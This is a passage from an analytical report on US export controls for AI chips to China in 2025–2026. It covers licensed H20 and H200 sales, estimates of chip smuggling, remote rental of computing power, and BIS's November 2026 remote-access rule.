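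Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department could do this. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued that May, concluded that a blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The decision didn't restart enforcement, but lawyers at Pillsbury warned exporters that the old rule was still law and that the government has five years to bring a case.

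Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries posed a worse problem. Since 2023, sales of advanced chips to them had required a licence almost anywhere in the world. When BIS wrote the diffusion rule, it narrowed the 2023 requirement to weaker chips because the new worldwide requirement already covered the best ones. Once officials stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could read the regulations as no longer preventing the sale of the best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

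BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS said that the pause had always applied only to the newer destination-based requirements, and that Chinese-owned buyers still needed licences. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had already made such sales, and blamed the 2025 announcement for partly suspending the controls. The guidance doesn't prove that any sales took place, but it suggests that not everyone had understood the rules.

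The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. According to Holland & Knight, it removed the worldwide chip licence requirement, the exception for small orders, and the approvals for data centres along with their security conditions. The United Arab Emirates became subject to its own licence requirement, with an exception for deals involving only companies that the US government had approved in advance.

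BIS also deleted 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule that went with it. A developer can now send the weights of its best closed model to a data centre in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi without a licence under that code, and the building's security is mostly up to the developer and the landlord.

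## Licensed sales of the H20 and H200 to China

After trading chips to Gulf states for investment, the Trump administration tried allowing sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In April 2025 it had stopped sales of the H20, the strongest Nvidia chip then legal to sell there. It reversed that decision three months later, and in December it offered China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing speed. Chinese companies wanted millions of these chips but probably got around a hundred thousand, because by then the Chinese government was restricting the chips too.

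### The H20, from April to October 2025

In April 2025 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips to China (Mathew, *US issues export licensing requirements for Nvidia, AMD chips to China*, 2025). According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or interconnect speed, neither of which counted towards the October 2023 thresholds.

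The government told Nvidia that it was worried about the H20 ending up in "a supercomputer in China" and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so roughly 4,500 of them in one hall would meet BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer. ByteDance and Tencent had each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips of the H20's generation in 2024, including H20s, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*. The government therefore had good reason to worry, but the same reason had existed a year earlier.

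Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it couldn't easily sell to anyone else and for parts it had ordered to make more. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter before the requirement took effect.

In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips at least as good as the H20, according to the Shorouk News report *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. Lutnick also said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

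John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied that the H20 was far better than anything China could make, especially in its memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he thought officials should stop comparing the H20 with Nvidia's best chips and compare it with the best chip China could produce in large numbers. He wanted a limit that stayed just ahead of that chip. This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, except that it starts from China's level instead of America's.

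Lutnick and Moolenaar were each partly right. If Huawei's 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, it has about four times the H20's processing speed. But the H20 has faster memory, Chinese programmers prefer Nvidia's software, and Nvidia could deliver hundreds of thousands of H20s.

The licences were delayed. In early August officials described the worst backlog of export licence applications in over thirty years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. BIS then began issuing the licences after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down.

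It was unclear whether the government could lawfully take the money. Several former officials pointed out in Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. A BIS official said that the licences themselves did not mention the arrangement. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, complained that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". His complaint is hard to rebut, because a payment to the Treasury in August did not reduce any danger that had justified blocking H20 sales in April. If there was no such danger, the government had cost Nvidia billions of dollars without improving security.

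By then the Chinese government had its own objections. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. The question had some basis, since members of Congress had recently proposed that exported chips report their location. In the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that some officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. By December, Beijing had barred both state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

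Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of sales in the quarter before the ban. At around $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips. The government's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

### What a slow chip is good for

The H20 is poor at training a model from scratch, although Moolenaar cited reports that Tencent had used it to train its Hunyuan-Large model. Its fast memory makes it much better at running finished models, and therefore at reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train reasoning models.

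Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and learning from them. For a model with $N$ weights, generating one word takes about $2N$ operations and learning from it takes about $6N$, so generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic. It can still take most of the time, because the chip is often idle until data arrives from memory.

Suppose that an H100 uses 5 per cent of its processing speed while generating and 40 per cent while learning. The time per word, in arbitrary units, is then

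$$\frac{2}{0.05} + \frac{6}{0.40} = 40 + 15 = 55.$$

Learning takes 6.7 times as long on an H20 as on an H100, or 100 units. But generation depends on memory speed, and the H20's memory is about 19 per cent faster, so generation time falls from 40 units to about 34. A developer who owns both kinds of chip would do better to use the H20s for generation and the H100s for learning.

If a developer with 10,000 H100s added about 22,000 H20s to do the generating, the H100s would use 15 units on each word instead of 55, and the whole process would run 3.7 times as fast. Yet the H20s would increase the developer's total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses, by only a third, so a regulator who counted TPP would badly underestimate the sale's effect.

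The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, and it matters a lot because the H20 loses its advantage when developers generate many attempts at once. Still, the example shows why a slow chip with fast memory can be worth more to a developer that already has some good chips, as the largest Chinese companies did, than to one that has none.

### Trump's offer of the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Both chips have the same TPP, far over the 2023 limit.

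Trump said that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, while Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest ones. The more ambitious argument, which Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes to internal discussions, was that H200 sales could slow China's push to make its own chips without the United States losing its lead.

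The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, was well over the limit. The rule also covered weaker chips already on sale in the United States. This resolved an inconsistency in Trump's announcement, which for a few weeks had seemed to let China buy the H200 but not the older H100.

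BIS limited each product's exports to China and Macau to half the computing power sold in that product for American use. The count of American sales begins when the chip first goes on the market. If Americans have ever bought a million of some chip, up to half a million can go to China, even if every American customer has since switched to something better. The limit ensures that American customers get more of any given chip than China does, but it does not cap China's total. Each product has its own limit, so exports of several similar products could add up to a great deal.

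An exporter also had to certify that its sales to China wouldn't delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers needed. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment to check that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter had claimed.

The testing had to take place in the United States, and the easier review applied only to exports from there. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import them into the United States before exporting them to China. This also let the government collect its money through a tariff. Under a separate measure, the chips faced a 25 per cent tariff on entry, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. An import tariff is legally much safer than a licence fee or an export tax. Some news reports list the 25 per cent among the conditions of the BIS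 rule, but the rule doesn't mention it.

### What BIS asked of the buyers

BIS barred sales for military or military-intelligence use and for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer had to screen its customers so that no military organisation could use the chips remotely. It also had to describe the physical security of its data centre and name its intended remote users in China, Russia and five other countries. BIS said it would check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which does not specify how it would check what a Chinese buyer lets its customers do.

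These conditions do almost nothing to stop a civilian company from building dangerous AI. A developer could train a very capable model on licensed H200s without testing whether it helps people make pathogens, and without telling anyone how it will keep the model under control. The ban on weapons use applies to what the buyer and its users intend, so if a careless company publishes a model and a stranger later uses it to design a virus, the company may still have kept every promise in the licence.

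Only the condition on model weights comes close to addressing this problem. Buyers that rent out computing power, and their customers, had to promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agreed. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of its Qwen models, so the promise, read literally, might have stopped it from publishing a model trained on H200s. But BIS doesn't say whether publication counts as a transfer, and the export regulations generally don't restrict published information, so it's doubtful that anyone intended this. The purpose was more likely to keep a model from reaching the Chinese military through a cloud company.

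Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, so the administration could have asked for more, such as safety tests. But the federal government didn't require American developers to run such tests, so demanding them from Alibaba would have been awkward, and Beijing might well have refused to let Alibaba agree.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the licence applications for AI chips. Mast had sponsored a bill to let Congress block such sales, so he had a reason to make the numbers look alarming, but the numbers came directly from the administration.

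Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, companies asked to export 3,444,160 chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5 per cent. Of the 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, refused one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing 23, according to the Russian-language report *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026).

| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved |
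|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Social media (TikTok) | 150,000 |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | 150,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Web search | 43,000 |
| Li Auto | Cars | 8,260 |
| Great Wall Motor | Cars | 4,800 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 |
| All others, by subtraction | | about 345,000 |

Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips for each of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips for DiDi. Officials may have capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier. That would explain why Tencent got approval for everything it asked for while Alibaba got approval for a small fraction of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted.

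Five of the returned applications were for data centres that ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba would use in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Nvidia had wanted to send more than 1.1 million chips to these sites. The returns were to be expected, because the January rule had kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. If the total of 3.4 million chips includes these requests, as seems likely from the number of applications, BIS approved nearly 38 per cent of the chips meant for China itself.

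Former National Security Council official Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon associates with China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. He doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. These companies were Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. But Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, note that only Tencent was firmly on the Pentagon's list at the time. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list soon afterwards, and put them back in June. Being listed also doesn't bar a company from buying chips. McGuire's criticism is strongest for Tencent's 150,000 chips, 17 per cent of the total.

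None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia had hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but Beijing had not agreed. Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 and considered requiring companies to buy a fixed proportion of Chinese chips with every order. In July, Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

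Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of the numbers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation, about 2 per cent of its revenue. In the quarter before, such sales had been less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If the H200 sells for about $25,000 (an assumption, but not a wild one), $2.4 billion would buy at most

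$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{9}}{25{,}000} = 96{,}000 \text{ chips},$$

or 11 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May. AMD's deliveries would come on top of that.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, is hard to reconcile with this. It cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. At the same price they would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia reported. Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned most of them, in which case they wouldn't yet count as sales, or the figure may be wrong. Another Reuters source said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, which is much more consistent with the accounts.

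On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, even under existing licences, and that its forecasts assumed no further sales. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt, and Nvidia didn't say whether it was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Huang had resigned the week before, after the disclosure of his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence, and that the company faced new scrutiny over its business in China. BIS had also released its much stricter rule on remote access the day before Nvidia's announcement.

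### Would more sales have made China dependent?

The administration's argument for selling depends on Nvidia's software as much as its chips. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes months of work and introduces bugs. Few Chinese developers will switch as long as they can buy Nvidia chips. Huawei then loses customers whose revenue and feedback would help it improve, and the US can still cut China off later.

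Chinese companies' behaviour fits this argument. They asked for far more H200s than BIS would approve. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that still needed no licence, worth over $35 billion at list price. A manager at a Chinese cloud company told Reuters in December 2025 that China's leading models still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

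The administration hoped that chip imports would slow the progress of Chinese chipmakers, and Beijing seems to have accepted this reasoning. Its officials hesitated over the H200 partly because they feared that effect. But Lutnick had described the strategy on television, and a government that recognizes it can refuse to buy the chips.

Beijing chose to buy some American chips while limiting its dependence on them. In December 2025 it added Chinese AI chips to the list that guides public purchasing, according to Semafor's *China encourages AI companies to buy domestic chips* (2025). By July 2026 officials were telling companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. China would thus import chips for training, the work its own chips did worst, and Huawei would keep the larger and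 easier market for running models. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had remarked early on that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

American policy had weakened the argument too. A buyer will depend on a supplier only if it expects supplies to continue, and Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to warn against relying on Nvidia could point to that three-month cutoff. Each cutoff gives China more reason to avoid relying on American chips, so a later one would have less effect.

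The dependence argument isn't wrong about developers, but it assumes China's government won't intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already aims for self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as its own become more capable. If Beijing had allowed the sales, they might have delayed that policy by a year or two, but they are much less likely to have ended it.

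Moolenaar made the critics' case in a letter to Lutnick four days after Trump's announcement. He wrote that "aggregate computing power", not the efficiency of each chip, would remain "the engine of progress", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. On this view, selling the H200 is still a concern even though the chip is a generation or two old.

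The approvals were large enough to matter on that measure. The H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and the MI325X is about 30 per cent faster, so the 879,868 chips approved have at least as much computing power as the same number of H100s. The highest forecast from the Wall Street Journal's sources for Huawei's output in all of 2026 is equivalent to at most about 900,000 H100s. BIS had therefore approved roughly as much computing power in six months as Huawei might make in a year, and perhaps several times as much if the lower estimates of Huawei's output are right.

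The surge that Moolenaar feared did not come because Beijing rejected most of the chips, so his prediction about its effects remains untested. The rejection suggests that the Chinese government cares less about total computing power in the short run than Moolenaar did, or at least that it will give up a good deal of computing power to protect Huawei.

Other critics worried more about China's armed forces. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such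 chips "integral to modern military applications". Beijing's restraint is less reassuring here, because several Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 chips, which would be plenty for a military laboratory. Whether China's military can use them depends on the customer screening that those companies promised.

Server prices in China suggest that the licensed sales did not meet demand. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no American company could legally sell there, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

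## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

The Blackwell servers on offer in mainland China in late 2026 had almost certainly arrived illegally. Prosecutors pursued smugglers, but usually long after the chips had been shipped. Chinese developers could also rent time on such chips in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which appeared to be legal until November 2026. Smuggling and renting probably gave them much more computing power than the licensed H200 sales did.

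### False buyers and replica servers

Smugglers usually send restricted chips to China through another country. In the cases prosecutors have described, a company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore typically orders the servers, claims it will use them itself, and sends them on. The seller's paperwork may look ordinary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls assume someone can verify who is using the chips after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

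In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two sums, since prosecutors don't claim that everything the intermediary bought ended up in China.

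On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false papers about who would use them. In Taiwan, authorities accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its best chips. The group allegedly gave Japan as the destination, and 74 of the servers reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

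These are all still allegations, but one American case has ended in guilty pleas. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder admitted in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s over about eight months.

Investigators tend to uncover chip smuggling late. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The shipments had allegedly begun in October 2022, the same month as the controls. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, investigators in such cases pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

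### Counting chips that people are hiding

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the first serious estimates of chip smuggling into China. Its central estimate was 140,000 AI chips in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for loose cards. Together the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can claim anything, and it also drew on press reports.

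*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, gives a more careful estimate. Epoch AI first added up the diverted or missing chips that appear in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for undetected smuggling and for suspicious shipments that may never have reached China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of that interval is close to the documented total, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected.

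Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive China's, because China doesn't regard importing the chips as a breach of American law. Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for 80,000 chips. Countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods changing ships on the way, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of smuggling.

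The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, the firm that Patel and colleagues write for. In November 2026 it claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It did not publish its method, and the conversion into chips depends on what the gigawatts include. Tom's Hardware divided by the power rating of the chips alone and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. But a data centre also has to power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per H200 for everything, 1.5 gigawatts would be

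$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{9}}{1{,}400} \approx 1.1 \text{ million chips},$$

which is inside Epoch AI's range. The 1.5 million B200s, on the other hand, would equal about 3.4 million H100s, twice the top of it. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may therefore agree or disagree wildly.

Other published figures are less useful than they look. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation based on contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. The investigation is good evidence that the trade was thriving, but it covers only three months of 2025. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has used a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, which, according to Expansión, assumes that smugglers take 4 per cent of planned American production.

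Even on Epoch AI's median estimate, prosecutions have covered only a small part of the trade. The amount Hao Global admitted, plus the amounts prosecutors allege reached China in the New York and California cases, comes to $970 million. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 24,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate.

### Renting the chips next door

A Chinese company could use Blackwell chips without going through smugglers. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu explained in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could lawfully import the chips, and a customer in Shenzhen could use them remotely.

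The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad applied to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. Companies generally took this to cover a Chinese firm that bought chips for use in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian firm that bought chips and rented out time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the text did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS's older advice on renting also supported the companies' reading.

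Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and said ByteDance was also among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

Most of the three gigawatts must have held ordinary servers or stood unfinished, though. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need under 0.4 gigawatts. If they were all H100s working on one job, they could still complete the training run of $10^{26}$ operations in about 11 days. Some of them served customers with no connection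 to China, and smugglers may have sent others on to China.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent worldwide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates an upper limit of 9 million H100 equivalents, the amount available for anyone to rent. This is what remains of the roughly 20 million that American companies sold between 2022 and 2025 after subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent chips out, and what the leading American laboratories have reserved. Chinese customers use an unknown share of the 9 million, but renting just 7 per cent of it would give them about as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, which excludes rented computing power.

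Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a developer rented its chips or bought smuggled ones. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, claims that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The researcher Will DePue says that the weights Moonshot and DeepSeek published show signs of training on Blackwell chips. Fernholz points out that even if DePue is right, the chips could have been in a data centre abroad, in which case the developers may have broken no law.

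### Seventeen months to list Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company from the first section, openly rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. American investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Its case has moved slowly, and is the best-documented example of how enforcement works when investigators suspect a large buyer.

The Associated Press reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, stopped selling to the company in June. American agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the inquiry. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until late November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

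Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. Trump said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed it to avoid worsening relations with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*. If so, the government was suspicious enough to act but held back for diplomatic reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren makes the more serious allegation that the Commerce Department silenced its own investigators, but she cited only unspecified reports in the opening statement published by Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

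Congress then questioned Nvidia on three consecutive days. Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November, testified to House committee leaders in private on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had accepted that some American AI chips were reaching China illegally, which he had previously denied (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). Two days later Huang told senators in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026)).

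Huang said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. But he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after failing to get access for some shipment inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He had known of a federal investigation since 2024.

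Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified on 2 December, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast concluded Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company". It is hard to judge how serious the contradictions are without the House transcripts.

The November rule depends heavily on sellers to screen buyers, which is risky whether or not Huang's account is true. If it is entirely true, the company with the best information about the AI chip market could not identify buyers beyond its customers' customers. If it isn't, Nvidia could have identified more of them and chose not to.

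Nvidia plans to hire a chief compliance officer and to require customers to run software that tracks its chips. Congress is considering its own measures, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, both of which have bipartisan support.

### Twelve million TPP

BIS gave three dangers as reasons for the remote-access rule: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the global military balance (Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores, so the limit is

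$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, or four racks of Nvidia's GB300. The training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 758 H100s more than ten years. The AI diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

The rule limits the total computing power that companies use, whereas BIS had spent the previous four years limiting the power of single chips. It adds together everything a data centre rents to the restricted companies, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit. It also counts "linked data centers", separate sites that work together over a network as a unified whole, so an operator can't get round the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings.

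The limit is weaker against a customer that rents a little computing power from each of many unconnected providers. Chips scattered this way are nearly useless for training one large model, but they work well for running many copies of a finished one.

BIS also considers whom the data centre's customers serve. A supplier may need a licence if the data centre rents to, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it. The supplier must now obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

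Data-centre operators have duties too, even if someone else imported the chips. BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer, so a Thai operator that installed its chips to serve local banks would need permission before renting 1,000 of its H100s to ByteDance. Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what happens to an operator whose application is still pending when the period ends.

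The exception for recommendation systems covers only those that do nothing except "rank, filter, or suggest", so a chatbot that also recommends films doesn't qualify. But an operator can train a recommender and then use the same chips to train a language model, and the supplier would have to rely largely on what the operator told it about the change.

### Different terms for different countries

BIS separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces controls. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports each month which chips it sent, how many, to whom and when.

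The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and it waives the licence if it has approved the recipient and all the end users in advance. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to the Emirates.

| Destination | Buyer | Licence to receive the chips | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five added countries | American-owned | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
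| The five added countries | Others | Yes, case by case | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Approved in advance | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Others | Yes, presumption of approval | Yes |
| Germany or Japan | Not Chinese-owned | No | Yes |
| United States | Any data-centre operator | No, not an export | No |

The bottom row is surprising because the rule's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting thousands of chips in Virginia. As National Law Review points out, chips in an American data centre have never left the country. American courts and police at least have authority over such a data centre, but someone who thinks Chinese developers should not have the computing power at all will find these rentals hard to accept.

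BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

### Doubts about authority and enforcement

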